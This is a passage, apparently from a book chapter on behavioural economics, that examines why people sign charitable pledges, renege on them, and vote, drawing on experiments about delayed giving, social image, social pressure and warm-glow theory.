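Someone who signs a pledge decides to give before she pays, so it matters when she feels the private benefit. Suppose she gets all of it when she pays, and that pB is negligible. Let δ be the weight she puts today on something a week away. A δ of 0.9 is unrealistically low for a single week, but it makes the arithmetic easier to follow. Giving today is worth w − c to her, and pledging to give next week is worth δ(w − c).

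If w is 6 and c is 5, giving now is worth 1 and pledging is worth 0.9, so she gives now. If w is 4, giving now is worth −1 and pledging is worth −0.9, so she refuses both. Nobody pledges when they could give now instead. A charity asking people to give next week should also recruit the same people as one asking them to give today, because in both cases people agree only if w exceeds c.

Andreoni and Serra-Garcia (2021), in *Time inconsistent charitable giving*, tested this with students at the University of California, San Diego, who came to the laboratory twice, a week apart. In the first week, every student made a final decision on whether to give $5 of their participation fee to GiveDirectly, a charity that makes cash grants to poor households in Africa. The share who agreed was 31% when the gift came out of that day's fee and 45% when it came out of the following week's fee.

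In half of the sessions, students received $6 in the first week and $20 in the second, so a $5 gift took nearly all of the first fee and a quarter of the second. The unequal fees can't explain the result, because the gap was at least as large in the sessions that paid $15 each week. The rise was larger among women (from 30% to 50%) than among men (from 32% to 39%).

Andreoni and Serra-Garcia explain this by supposing that people get a share γ of the benefit w as soon as they decide to give. A pledge is then worth (γ + δ(1 − γ))w − δc, because a person who pledges discounts all of the cost c but only part of the benefit. If γ is 0.5, δ is 0.9 and c is 5, a pledge is worth 0.95w − 4.5. A person with a w of 4.8 pledges, although she would have refused to give on the spot. A person with a w of 6 also prefers to pledge, because a pledge is worth 1.2 to her and giving now is worth 1. So everyone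 who gives does so by pledging, and they all pay as long as they don't reconsider.

This recruits only people whose w is between about 4.74 and 5. With a more realistic δ of 0.99, the range shrinks to between 4.97 and 5, which can hardly explain a 50% rise. In an earlier version of *Time-Inconsistent Charitable Giving* (2016), Andreoni and Serra-Garcia said the effect seemed too large for discounting alone. They suggested that donors enjoy the decision again when the payment falls due. Suppose a donor gets 1.5 from deciding and 3 from paying. Giving today brings her 4.5 at a cost of 5, so she refuses. If she can give next week instead, she gets the 1.5 twice, for a total of 6, and accepts.

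A rival explanation is that people want to give but are tempted to keep money they already have. If so, they should welcome a chance to commit in advance. In a second experiment, Andreoni and Serra-Garcia asked 163 students twice whether they would give $5 in the second week, once a week ahead and once on the day. A random draw decided which answer counted, and the students chose in advance whether the earlier answer would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of counting.

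About 23% of the students agreed only when asked in advance, and 14% agreed only on the day. Those who agreed only in advance fit a theory of temptation, and if they foresaw their own weakness they should have chosen 90%. Nearly two-thirds of them chose 10%, which let them say yes at an expected cost of about 50 cents. They may have wanted the pleasure of agreeing more than they wanted to give.

These choices don't rule out temptation altogether, because people who don't foresee their weakness have no reason to commit in advance. Andreoni and Serra-Garcia acknowledge that such people, if they are present-focused and slightly prefer flexibility, could produce some of the same pattern. The effect of delay may not be general. Two earlier studies found that people who divide money with a stranger keep more for themselves when the division takes place later, while a study that asked people to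 divide work found the reverse.

Benefit at the decision also creates a problem for pledges that people can revoke, because the signer has already had that benefit by the time payment is due. If she reconsiders then, only half of w remains to set against the full cost of 5, so she pays only if w is at least 10. A revocable pledge could then reduce giving, because someone with a w of 7 would have given on the spot but instead pledges and changes her mind. According to the appendix to *The Pledging Puzzle*, a donor who foresaw this would give at once to commit herself, and only people with a w above 10 would pledge.

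### Pledging in order to refuse later

None of this explains why anyone would pledge without meaning to pay. Andreoni and Serra-Garcia (2021), in *The Pledging Puzzle*, add the discomfort of refusing. Suppose refusing a request in person lowers a person's payoff by 2, and reneging on a pledge a week later also lowers it by 2. She gets 2 from giving, half of it when she decides, and the gift costs 5. As before, δ is 0.9. The table shows her payoff from each choice.

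| Course | Value to her |
|---|---|
| Refuse now | −2 |
| Give now | −3 |
| Pledge and pay | −2.6 |
| Pledge and renege | −1.8 |

She pledges and intends to renege, because that puts off the unpleasant moment. This result is fragile. If reneging costs 2.4, because she has broken her word as well as refused, then pledging and reneging is worth −2.16 and she refuses at once. With a δ of 0.99, she would pledge insincerely only if reneging cost less than about 2.02. So people who pledge insincerely either discount future embarrassment much more steeply than money, are hardly bothered by breaking this kind of promise, or get something else from pledging.

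The simple version also implies that nobody gives on the spot, since everyone willing to give would rather pledge. Andreoni and Serra-Garcia correct this by adding image benefits. Giving at once is the clearest sign of generosity, so the most willing donors do that. People who pledge look generous for at least a week.

On this account, a pledge by itself should raise giving only slightly, but it identifies people who find refusing uncomfortable and aren't keen enough to give straight away. A charity that made reneging more uncomfortable for these people could turn some of them into donors.

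### The pledging experiment

To test this, Andreoni and Serra-Garcia again asked students in San Diego for $5 for GiveDirectly. One group could give now or refuse, another could pledge or refuse, and a third could give now, pledge or refuse. The experimenters avoided the word "pledge". Students who chose to donate the following week knew that the experimenters would ask them again and that their decision would become final only then. Soon after the first session, the experimenters emailed a random selection of the pledgers to thank them. Every pledger had to confirm or renege at the second session. The table leaves out the students who didn't return for it, about 8% of the total.

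| Options in the first week | Gave at once | Pledged | Pledgers who reneged (no email / email) | Gave in the end (no email / email) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give now or refuse | 30.9% | | | 30.9% |
| Pledge or refuse | | 65.5% | 46.9% / 42.5% | 34.8% / 37.7% |
| Give now, pledge or refuse | 21.3% | 48.2% | 70.8% / 47.9% | 35.4% / 46.4% |

The option to pledge more than doubled the number of students who said yes, but without the email it raised final giving by only about four points, which could easily be due to chance. As the theory predicts, pledgers who had turned down the option of giving at once were the least reliable, and 70.8% of them reneged. This was mostly because the more reliable students had chosen to give at once. Among all students who said yes in either way, about half backed out, whether or not they had been able to give at once.

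The thank-you email cut reneging from 70.8% to 47.9% among students who had chosen to pledge when they could have given at once. Final giving in this group was about 15 percentage points higher than when students could only give now or refuse. The email made little difference among students who could only pledge or refuse. Andreoni and Serra-Garcia attribute this to the second group including the keenest donors, which left fewer waverers to persuade.

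The 70.8% who reneged were 17 of only 24 people, because three-quarters of the 95 pledgers in that group received the email. The drop to 47.9% has a p-value of 0.051. The 15-point rise in giving is based on more people. Andreoni and Serra-Garcia report a standard error of about 2.5 points for it, which looks too small, because the sampling error among the 165 students who could only give now is about 3.6 points by itself. A rough calculation from the numbers of students gives a standard error of about 5 points for the difference. The rise is still clearly above zero, but its true size could be from about 5 to 25 points.

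At the end of the experiment, pledgers who had been able to give at once reported more pressure to donate and more regret if they had received the email, but they liked the charity no more or less. This fits the idea that the email raised the cost of reneging. Guilt fits especially well, because an email saying that the gift will make a difference to a family tells the pledger that someone now expects it. A taste for keeping one's word shouldn't depend on an email sent after the pledge, unless the email persuades people that they have made a promise. Andreoni and Serra-Garcia count guilt, the taste for keeping one's word and social pressure as costs of reneging, and the experiment can't separate them.

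The high rate of reneging is also weak evidence about solemn promises, because the students had agreed only to decide later. Compared with the earlier experiment, letting people change their minds seems to lead more of them to agree but fewer to pay. When the decision to give next week was final, 45% agreed and all of them were bound to pay. When students could change their minds, 65.5% agreed but only about 35% paid. The comparison is loose because the two groups come from different papers.

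The guilt of breaking one's word has more to outweigh when a pledge falls due every year. Suppose a signer of the 10% Pledge has an income of 40, so she gives 4 a year, and the giving brings her a benefit worth 2.5 a year. She is 1.5 worse off every year. If she has thirty years left, reneging now would save her 45, so a single pang of conscience worth 10 wouldn't keep her to her word. It would only if she had six years or fewer left. People who keep such a pledge for decades probably either get a benefit from giving that covers most of what they give, or would feel guilty every year after breaking their promise.

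### Pledges outside the laboratory

Delay seems to help charities outside the laboratory too. According to Andreoni and Serra-Garcia, Anna Breman found that people who already gave monthly to a charity were more likely to agree to increase their donations when the increase would start a month later. These donors didn't have to do anything more to keep their word, because the larger payments would continue until they stopped them.

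Pledges that require a further step have done much worse. Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Angelo Mele studied an application that broadcast people's donation pledges to their contacts on social media. Some users later deleted their pledges. The researchers' campaigns reached 6.4 million users and drew many clicks and likes, but were followed by only 30 donations. In a German field experiment, Johannes Meyer and Egon Tripodi invited visitors waiting at a local government office to pledge to give blood. More people pledged when others could see them do it, but almost none of the pledgers donated. In 2018, Toke Fosgaard and Adriaan Soetevent also found that many people broke pledges to give money to charity.

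Pledges to vote have a better record. During the 2016 American election, Mia Costa, Brian Schaffner and Alicia Prevost compared young people who had the chance to pledge to vote with others who received ordinary material encouraging them to vote. Pledging raised turnout by 3.7 points overall, and by 5.6 points among people who had never voted. A pledge may work partly as a reminder, so these figures don't measure only the value of keeping one's word.

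Ann-Kathrin Koessler and her co-authors tried a similar idea with taxes in Switzerland, inviting taxpayers to promise to pay on time and offering a reward for doing so. The promise improved payment only when the reward was something other than money. Taxpayers owe the money whether or not they promise, so a promise to pay on time commits them to much less than a promise to give.

The size of k may explain much of this pattern. Someone who half intends to vote needs only a small push on the day, and a mild dislike of breaking her word can be enough. Someone who pledged to give blood because other people were watching may be far from wanting to give it, and nobody is watching when she has to make an appointment.

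## Reputation, self-image and social pressure

A person who signs a pledge publicly may gain others' good opinion whether or not the pledge succeeds. This reputational benefit is therefore part of w, and counting signatures can't separate it from warm glow. But warm glow depends only on what she does, while the reputational benefit also depends on who sees her sign and what they conclude about her.

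Donors seem to like getting credit for their gifts. Bénabou and Tirole (2006) report in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* that anonymous gifts typically make up less than 1% of donations, although they bring the same tax deduction and people widely consider them the most admirable. This is weak evidence by itself, since a donor who doesn't care about credit has no reason to ask for anonymity either.

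### Honour and stigma

Bénabou and Tirole treat a good deed as a signal. People differ in how much they value doing good for its own sake, and others can't observe this directly, so they infer it from what people do. The image benefit of an act is its visibility multiplied by observers' estimate of how generous the person is. Visibility covers the chance that others will notice, how many will hear of it and how long they will remember. In the example below, it also includes how much the person cares what others think.

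Suppose the warm glow that people would get from signing a pledge is spread evenly from 0 to 10, with an average of 5, and the most generous people sign. Honour is how far observers raise their estimate of someone above the average when she signs, and stigma is how far they lower it below the average when she doesn't.

| Share who sign | Average warm glow of signers | Average warm glow of non-signers | Honour of signing | Stigma of not signing |
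|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 7.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 5.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

As more people sign a pledge, signers look less exceptional and non-signers look meaner, so the honour of signing falls and the stigma of not signing rises. The image benefit of signing over not signing is visibility multiplied by the sum of honour and stigma. In this example the sum is always 5.

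Suppose the cost of signing is 8, the visibility is 0.6 and the chance that one signature decides the result is negligible. The image benefit is then 3, so everyone with a warm glow of at least 5 signs, which is half the population. If signatures were secret, only the 20% with a warm glow of at least 8 would sign. The least generous signer has a w of 8, but observers can't tell from her signature that 3 of it comes from having an audience.

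The distinction matters for judging whether a campaign leaves people better off. Publicity has added 30% of the population to the list. These people have warm glows between 5 and 8, so on average they give up 1.5 more than they get back in warm glow. Reputation doesn't make up for this across the population, because signers gain 1.5 each and non-signers lose 1.5 each, for a total of zero. Bénabou and Tirole therefore call reputation-seeking socially wasteful in itself, though the extra signatures may do enough good for the cause to justify it.

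The sum of honour and stigma stays constant only because each level of generosity is equally common. If ungenerous people are rare and the number of people at each level rises in proportion to the level, the sum is about 3.4 when 10% sign and 5.1 when 90% sign, so each new signer increases the pressure on the rest. If very generous people are rare instead, the sum falls from 5.1 to 3.4, and each new signer makes signing less attractive to others.

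When ungenerous people are rare and reputation matters a lot, the same community can settle on opposite norms. Suppose visibility is 6 and the cost of signing is 35. If everyone signs, observers assume that anyone who refuses is the least generous person in the community. Her reputation falls 6.67 below the average signer's, which at a visibility of 6 is a loss of 40. That is more than the cost of signing, so even people with no warm glow sign. If nobody signs, observers would assume that a lone signer is the most generous person. She would gain 20 in reputation and at most 10 in warm glow, for a total below the cost of 35, so nobody signs.

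Bénabou and Tirole expect stigma to dominate for behaviour like crime, since having no criminal record brings little honour, and honour to dominate for rare acts such as donating an organ. Stigma is also weaker when people may have an excuse. In the table's last row, 10% of people, whatever their character, have never heard of the pledge, and observers can't tell who they are. The stigma of not signing then falls from 4.5 to about 2.1. Most people who haven't signed the 10% Pledge have presumably never considered it, so observers can infer almost nothing about them from their not signing, and any image benefit must come from honour. A workplace appeal that reaches every employee creates much more stigma.

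What observers admire also affects how much people give. In the dictator game, where one person decides how to split money with a stranger, many people give exactly half. Someone who only weighed fairness against money might give 40% or 45%, so exact halves should be uncommon. *Social Image and the 50-50 Norm* (Andreoni and Bernheim, 2009) adds the assumption that people like to be seen as fair, and the resulting model fits laboratory results closely. A person who gives 45% shows that fairness wasn't quite worth the last 5% to her, so she may prefer to give half. A pledge with a recognised figure, such as a tenth of income, could raise people's giving to that figure in the same way.

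### When rewards and publicity spoil the signal

If a campaign pays people to sign, observers can no longer tell a generous signer from one who wanted the money. The lost image benefit can therefore outweigh the reward. Bénabou and Tirole cite an experiment by Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson, who invited 238 people to join a blood-donor programme. Without payment, 52% of the women and 28% of the men agreed. When the researchers offered about $7, the women's rate fell to 30% and the men's rose to 37%. When people could give the $7 to a charity, the rates were 53% and 33%.

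A fixed warm glow can't explain why fewer women joined when offered payment, because the payment would have made joining more attractive. Bénabou and Tirole suggest that women care more about appearing compassionate, to others and to themselves. The experiment didn't measure that concern separately, so some women may instead have thought it wrong to sell blood.

Publicity can also weaken the signal. If some people care much more about their reputation than others do, observers start to suspect that anyone who does good in public is doing it for show. Under Bénabou and Tirole's assumptions, when publicity is already high, making an act eight times as visible only doubles the average image benefit.

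Recent experiments support this caution. Goette and Tripodi (2024), in *The Limits of Social Recognition?*, ran three studies on blood donation and found that simply asking people to donate worked at least as well as offering social recognition. Their survey experiment with donors indicates that recognition backfires for people whom others already regard as good citizens. Such people have little honour left to gain, and others could suspect them of seeking attention.

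*Forecasted vs. Actual Generosity in Image-Concern Interventions* covers ten studies in which 3,182 customers chose how much to pay for a product or service. Various attempts to make customers more conscious of their image had small and inconsistent effects on payments, although a separate group of 1,636 people had predicted large increases. Campaign organisers may also overestimate these effects, but paying for a product is a weaker sign of character than signing a pledge.

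### Others, oneself and the person who asks

In a signalling model, a person can be her own audience. Andreoni and Serra-Garcia say that a person engages in self-signalling if she acts as though she were unsure of her own character and were learning about it from her own behaviour. She presumably knows why she is signing a pledge when she signs it, but Bénabou and Tirole argue that people remember what they did better than what they felt. If she wonders years later whether she is generous, she can look at the pledge she signed.

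Social pressure is a separate motive. A person may hate to refuse a friend who asks her to sign, even if she doesn't expect the friend to think less of her. The discomfort of refusing raises w, but she would rather not have been asked.

These differences suggest a way to tell the motives apart. Someone who wants honour should seek an audience, while someone who fears stigma or dislikes refusing should avoid being asked. Secrecy should make no difference to someone who cares only about her opinion of herself.

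### Letters about neighbours' votes

Voting records are public in many American states, which gave political scientists an unusually clean way to vary who learns whether someone voted. Gerber, Green and Larimer (2008), in *Social Pressure and Voter Turnout*, divide the duty term D into the satisfaction of having done one's duty and the social consequences of others finding out whether one did. Before a primary election in Michigan in August 2006, they randomly assigned about 80,000 households to receive one of four letters and another 99,999 to receive none.

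| What the household received | Turnout |
|---|---|
| No letter | 29.7% |
| A reminder that voting is a civic duty | 31.5% |
| The reminder, and notice that researchers would study whether they voted | 32.2% |
| The reminder, the household's own voting record, and a promise to send an update after the election | 34.5% |
| All of this, with the neighbours' records as well | 37.8% |

Letters that appealed only to duty raised turnout by 1.8 percentage points, and letters that threatened to show neighbours whether the recipient had voted raised it by 8.1. Gerber and colleagues note that the larger effect rivals that of door-to-door canvassing. The letters didn't change what the election was worth to anyone, so concern for the outcome can't explain the difference.

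The letters differed in more than the size of the audience. Recipients of the last letter also learned how many of their neighbours voted, which may have changed their idea of what is normal. The letter with the household's own record may have worked partly through self-image, because people who live together often already know whether the others voted.

Gerber and colleagues also checked whether outside pressure weakens people's own motivation, as it might if people known to have voted seemed to be responding only to a threat. They found that the letters influenced frequent and infrequent voters about equally. The pressure may have done little to spoil voters' image because recipients could not easily tell which neighbours had voted because of a letter. The experiment took place in a quiet primary and excluded several kinds of voter, including anyone who hadn't voted in the 2004 general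 election.

Switzerland made the opposite change when it introduced postal voting, which made it easier to vote and harder for neighbours to see who had done so. According to Bénabou and Tirole, Patricia Funk found that overall turnout didn't rise and that it fell in small communes. In those communes, where neighbours are most likely to notice who walks to the polling station, a fall in w must have outweighed the fall in c.

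### Voting in order to tell others

Few people receive a letter that exposes their voting record, but many have friends who ask whether they voted. In *Voting to Tell Others* (2016), DellaVigna, List and colleagues estimate how much being asked adds to the value of voting. A non-voter who is asked can admit it and look bad, or lie and feel bad about lying. Suppose she values looking like a voter rather than a non-voter at $12 and would pay $7 to avoid lying. She lies, so having voted would have been worth $7 to her. If she values looking like a voter at only $3, she admits the truth, and having voted would have been worth $3. The image benefit of voting is therefore the smaller of the two amounts each time someone asks.

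This limit applies whenever nobody can check a claim. Someone who tells friends that she gives a tenth of her income can lie, just as a non-voter can lie about voting. A published list of signers removes that possibility, so being on the list can be worth more to her than avoiding a lie.

To measure the two amounts, DellaVigna and colleagues sent surveyors to 13,197 households near Chicago in 2011. They knew from official records that either all or none of the registered voters in each household had voted in the 2010 congressional election. The day before the visit, some households found a flyer announcing a survey, and others found a flyer that also mentioned a question about voting.

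Non-voters were about 20% less likely to open the door when the flyer mentioned voting, an effect similar to cutting the survey payment by $10. Voters were no more likely to open it, and if anything slightly less. On average, then, the experiment found shame among non-voters but no pride among voters. The signalling model predicts some honour even when most people vote, since a voter should still look better than the average person. DellaVigna and colleagues suggest that pride was absent because the area's many Democrats had little desire to discuss an election that had gone badly for them. Consistent with this, voters who had taken part in Republican primaries were more likely to open the door when they expected the question.

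Non-voters might also have avoided the survey because they dislike talking about politics, so the researchers tested how much people cared about the answer itself. If respondents said they hadn't voted, some would have a ten-minute survey shortened by eight minutes and others would get an extra $5. Without these incentives, about half of non-voters lied and said they had voted. The incentives cut that share by 12 percentage points. Among voters, the share who falsely denied voting rose by only 2 points, which could be chance. A dislike of politics can't easily explain why voters turned down time or money rather than say they hadn't voted.

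From these responses, DellaVigna and colleagues estimate that people value looking like a voter at about $7 on average each time a surveyor asks whether they voted, and value avoiding a lie at about the same amount. People reported that others had asked them about five times after the election. The estimated total value of being able to say one voted is $18 for voters and $13 for non-voters. These totals are less than five times $7 because many people care less than the average about how they look. Friends' opinions presumably matter more than a surveyor's, so the true value may be higher.

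Even so, the estimated effect on turnout is small. If nobody ever asked people whether they had voted, turnout would fall from 60% to about 58%. A direct test was less precise. Before the 2010 and 2012 elections, the researchers left flyers telling some households that they would come back and ask about voting. Compared with households that got a plain reminder, turnout was 1.3 points higher in 2010 and 0.1 points higher in 2012. Only the 2010 difference came close to statistical significance.

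Comparing these effects with the 8.1 points from the neighbours' letter suggests that the kind of audience matters a great deal. People can lie to a stranger who asks whether they voted, but not credibly to a neighbour who has the official record. The Michigan primary also had low turnout, and such appeals tend to work better in low-turnout elections.

### Pledges made in public

People who see someone make a pledge may not see whether she keeps it. Meyer and Tripodi (2021), in *Image Concerns in Pledges to Give Blood*, tested this in the German blood-donation experiment, with 614 people in the waiting room of Bonn's city hall. Participants were asked to pledge blood either to the Red Cross, which doesn't pay donors, or to a commercial blood bank that pays €20. Some answered privately on a tablet, while others had to answer aloud with strangers nearby. Participants were assigned to these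 versions at random.

About 22% pledged in private. The share was 4.1 percentage points higher among people who answered aloud, a difference well within what chance could produce. The estimated effect of answering aloud was 16.8 points larger for people who had come with friends or family than for those who had come alone (p = 0.042), which fits the idea that people care most about the opinion of those close to them. But the researchers couldn't assign companions at random, and people who visit city hall in company may be more sensitive to being watched. The pattern was clear only for the Red Cross. This also fits the signalling account, since a paid donation is weaker evidence of generosity, but the groups were too small to show that the results for the two organisations really differed.

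Only one of the 141 pledgers whose records the researchers could check donated, compared with four of the 455 people who hadn't pledged. These donations are too few to show whether public pledgers were more likely than private ones to keep their promise. People in the waiting room could hear a public pledge but would never learn whether the pledger donated. Meyer and Tripodi cite a similar result by Christine Exley and Jeffrey Naecker, who found that being observed made people more willing to commit to attending a workshop but no more likely to attend.

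In their third experiment on giving now or later, Andreoni and Serra-Garcia varied which decisions an audience learned about. When students' early decisions were public, more of them agreed to give in advance and then declined on the day. This tended to happen less when the audience could see both decisions. A campaign that wants signers to pay should make payment at least as visible as signing. The thank-you email in the pledging experiment may have worked partly by reminding pledgers that someone would notice whether they paid.

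### Avoiding the request

If people sign only because refusing is unpleasant, they should take any easy chance to avoid being asked. DellaVigna, List and Malmendier (2012), in *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving*, gave people that chance. In 2008 their fundraisers approached 7,668 households near Chicago on behalf of either a well-known local children's hospital or a charity from another state. One group of households had no warning. A second found a flyer on the doorknob a day earlier giving the hour of the visit. A third found the same flyer with a box to tick if they didn't want to be disturbed.

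Advance notice of a fundraiser's visit should make people who enjoy giving more likely to be at home, and people who give under pressure more likely to stay away. Without a flyer, 41% of households opened the door. The plain flyer reduced this by about a tenth, and the flyer with the box by almost a quarter. The plain flyer didn't change the share who gave, perhaps because it attracted some willing donors and put off some reluctant ones. The flyer with the box reduced the share who gave from 7% to about 5% for the hospital and from 5% to about 3% for the other charity. Nearly all of the drop was in gifts of $10 or less.

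DellaVigna and colleagues model social pressure as discomfort that is greatest when a person gives nothing and shrinks to zero as the gift approaches an acceptable amount. Suppose that amount is $10 and refusing causes a woman discomfort equivalent to losing $3.75. She values each dollar the charity receives from her at 70 cents, so she would not give unprompted. With a fundraiser at the door, each dollar she gives up to $10 also spares her 37.5 cents of discomfort, so it is worth $1.075 to her and she gives $10. This leaves her $3 worse off than if she had been out, but better off than if she had refused.

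The researchers estimate the cost of social pressure at $3.75 for the hospital and $1.44 for the other charity. They calculate that half of the donors would rather have avoided the visit, and that a visit for the hospital left the average household $1.10 worse off while raising only 24 cents after costs. These estimates cover only gifts that a stranger at the door could influence, and the same people may give willingly to other causes.

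Other explanations fit parts of the evidence. A flyer could make a charity look less respectable, but that should have reduced large gifts as well as small ones. People might also want to give but dislike talking to fundraisers. Only one of the 7,668 households gave by post or online instead, which counts against this, though someone who would give $5 at the door may not think it worth the effort to send it.

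Reputation is harder to rule out, because a person who isn't at home hasn't refused, and the fundraiser learns little about her. DellaVigna and colleagues point out that 12% of households offered the opt-out box ticked it, even though the fundraiser and perhaps the neighbours could see the tick. This suggests that discomfort mattered more than reputation, but ticking a box may still look better than saying no in person.

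### What anonymity can rule out

People who sign a pledge in secret, and believe that it will stay secret, can't be signing to impress others. Gifts in the fire experiment were anonymous, so the small warm glow that Vesterlund and colleagues estimated probably doesn't include much concern for reputation.

Comparing public with anonymous signing doesn't isolate the effect of reputation. A public signature can persuade others to join and so may raise the pledge's chance of success, which matters even to someone who cares only about the outcome. Bénabou and Tirole cite a 1967 study in which motorists were more likely to help a driver with a flat tyre if they had just seen someone else do so. Anonymity also removes the pleasure of publicly taking a side and makes it easier to break one's word. But it doesn't remove social pressure if a colleague hands over the form and waits for it, even if nobody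 reads the signature.

Self-image affects people's choices even when those choices are anonymous. In an experiment by Jason Dana and colleagues, which Bénabou and Tirole describe, people could choose not to find out how their decision would affect another person. Many who would otherwise have been generous chose not to know and then acted selfishly. Someone who cared only about the other person would have wanted the information, but someone who wants to think well of herself may prefer to have ignorance as an excuse.

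Adena and Huck (2020) report field evidence of the same concern in *Online Fundraising, Self-Image, and the Long-Term Impact of Ask Avoidance*. They studied a campaign for a youth project on a website that sold opera tickets, where no one was watching, and found that customers seemed to deceive themselves to preserve their self-image. Customers who faced more insistent requests also bought fewer tickets the following season. This suggests that online requests can cause some of the same discomfort as requests made in person.

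Secrecy can't separate self-image from warm glow, so a test has to change what signing reveals about the signer without changing the act itself. Giving people an excuse does this, and so does changing how many others sign. If nearly everyone signs, a signer learns little about herself from signing, even in private, but her contribution is still her own. For a cause without a success threshold, a researcher could tell some people deciding in secret whether to sign that 10% of those asked before them had signed, and others that 90% had. If only warm glow matters, both groups should respond the same way. If self-image matters too, the 10% figure should make signing more flattering and the 90% figure should make refusing more embarrassing. As in the first example, these two effects can cancel out, so equal signing rates wouldn't rule self-image out. Asking people afterwards how they felt about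 signing or refusing would give the researcher a better chance of detecting it.

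## What people's choice of options reveals about their motives

A signature shows that a person preferred signing to refusing once she was asked, but not whether she was glad to be asked. DellaVigna and colleagues tested this by letting households avoid a fundraiser. Decision theorists have a more general version of the test, in which a person chooses in advance which set of options, called a menu, she will face later.

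Someone who cares only about results judges a set of options by the one she will pick, so the options she won't use make no difference to her. Someone who enjoys choosing to give wants to keep the option of not giving, because without it giving would not be her choice. Someone who gives from shame or guilt would rather not have the generous option, because she could then keep her money with a clear conscience.

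### One pledge and three menus

Suppose a pledge costs 4 to join. The organisers can ask a person to join and let her refuse, enrol everyone automatically with no way out, or not ask her, in which case she doesn't join.

The table shows how much better or worse off each menu leaves four hypothetical people than if they had received no request. The altruist values what her money achieves at 5. The warm-glow giver values it at only 1 but gets 5 from giving freely. The reluctant giver also values it at 1, and refusing a request would cause her discomfort worth 5. The tempted giver values it at 5, but resisting the temptation to keep the money lowers her payoff by 0.5.

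| Person | Sign or refuse | Automatic enrolment | No request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Warm-glow giver | 2 | −3 | 0 |
| Reluctant giver | −3 | −3 | 0 |
| Tempted giver | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

All four sign when asked, so their signatures don't distinguish them. Even if an economist could measure w, it would be 5 for both the warm-glow giver and the reluctant giver. But the four rank the menus differently. The warm-glow giver most prefers being asked, the reluctant giver would rather not be asked, and the tempted giver would rather not have the option of refusing.

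Real automatic enrolment schemes usually let people leave. Because a warm-glow giver can still choose the selfish option, in theory she gets a warm glow from staying in. But she may not feel that she has given anything if all she did was not fill in a form.

### The freedom to be selfish

Evren and Minardi (2011), in *Warm-Glow Giving and Freedom to be Selfish*, turned the warm-glow giver's ranking into a theory. For each option a on a menu A, let x(a) be what it leaves her to spend on herself, and let x* be the most that any option on the menu would leave her. The value of the menu is

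V(A) = max U(a, x* − x(a)),

where the maximum is over the options on the menu. The difference x* − x(a) is her sacrifice, the private gain she gives up by choosing a. U never falls as the sacrifice grows. If it doesn't change at all, she gets no warm glow, and the formula reduces to ordinary choice by results.

Only efficient options count toward warm glow. An option is efficient if no other option on the menu would make one person better off without making somebody else worse off. A person who burns $10 therefore gets no warm glow, although she gives up as much as someone who donates $10.

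Evren and Minardi proved that a person's ranking of menus fits this formula if and only if it satisfies six axioms. Two are standard. She can rank all menus consistently, and a tiny change to a menu doesn't make its value jump. A third is that adding efficient options to a menu never makes her worse off, which rules out shame and temptation. A fourth is that, when a menu has only one option, she is never worse off if that option gives everybody at least as much as another would.

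The remaining two axioms describe the warm glow. One implies that its strength depends only on the option she chooses and the most selfish option available. If she can give 4 or nothing, adding the option of giving 1 doesn't change how she feels about giving 4. Under the other, if she would give anyway, she is no worse off when the selfish option becomes more selfish.

Together these make the warm glow depend on what the giver gives up, however much good the gift does. Giving up $10 feels the same whether others gain $1 or $100, so long as they gain something. Evren and Minardi acknowledge that people may not feel this way. They describe a version in which the glow also grows with the benefit to others, but they didn't find axioms that characterise it.

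### From the formula to giving and voting

A donor with income m could keep all of it. If she gives g, she keeps m − g, so her sacrifice is m − (m − g) = g. U then depends on her consumption, the charity's total and her own gift, as in Andreoni's model. If the government refunds a share of each gift, her sacrifice is a fixed fraction of g.

People's choice of options can also distinguish donors who would make the same gift from the same options. Suppose two sets of parents value their own consumption in the same way. Once their own needs are met, one set values each further dollar their child ends up with, and the other values each further dollar they bequeath, at the same constant rate. With the same savings, they leave the same bequest. Now suppose the state pays them an income supplement in old age, funded by a tax on the child, and cuts it by 30 cents for each dollar they have saved.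 The altruistic parents save as much as before, because they can undo any transfer through the bequest. For the warm-glow parents, an extra dollar saved increases the bequest by only 70 cents, so they save less.

To derive Riker and Ordeshook's model, take a voter whose cost c exceeds pB, her expected gain from influencing the result. Abstaining is then her most selfish option, and voting is a sacrifice of c − pB. If a sacrifice of s brings her a warm glow of f(s), with f(0) = 0, she votes when

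pB + f(c − pB) ≥ c.

The duty term D is f(c − pB), which is close to f(c) in a large election. Riker and Ordeshook treated D as independent of the cost c. Here D depends on c, so anything that makes voting or joining easier also makes it less satisfying.

A fine on people who abstain has the same effect, because it makes the selfish option less attractive. Suppose voting costs 4 and pB is negligible, and a woman gets a glow of 5 from a sacrifice of 4 but only 1 from a sacrifice of 2. Without a fine she votes and ends up 1 ahead. With a fine of 2, voting is a sacrifice of only 2, so it leaves her 3 behind. Abstaining leaves her 2 behind, so she abstains. This happens only when a fine reduces warm glow by more than the amount of the fine. If her glow from a sacrifice of 2 were 3, she would still vote.

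Evren and Minardi suggest that this effect explains why postal voting failed to raise turnout in parts of Switzerland. But postal voting made voting easier in every commune, so turnout in the small ones is better explained as having fallen because people were no longer seen going to vote.

The theory does better at explaining Ferguson and Flynn's finding that students gave less when they could also have taken the charity's money. Not taking it then counts as a sacrifice, and if each extra pound of sacrifice adds less glow than the one before, a gift on top of that sacrifice adds less glow than it would alone. But the experimenter offset every gift, so under the theory students could feel a glow from giving only if they counted the experimenter's savings as a benefit to somebody.

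In the version of the theory published in the *Economic Journal*, Evren and Minardi (2017) changed the source of the benefit. They describe a person who enjoys making a sacrifice to do good because it improves his social image. He makes a sacrifice only if he could have done something more selfish, so he too values having that option. In the terms used so far, this is an image benefit rather than warm glow, and it should disappear when nobody knows what he could have done. Wanting the selfish option to be available therefore doesn't establish that the benefit is private.

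### Shame, pride and temptation

*Ashamed to be selfish* (Dillenberger and Sadowski, 2012) models the opposite taste. Its decision maker first picks a menu in private and then picks from it while the recipient watches. She feels shame if she doesn't choose the option she considers most ethical, and the shame grows the further her choice is from that option. Evren and Minardi's giver instead compares her choice with the most selfish option and feels better the further she is from it. An earlier version, *Ashamed to be Selfish, Second Version* (Dillenberger and Sadowski, 2008), identifies a condition under which an experimenter who records only the final choice can't distinguish shame from altruism.

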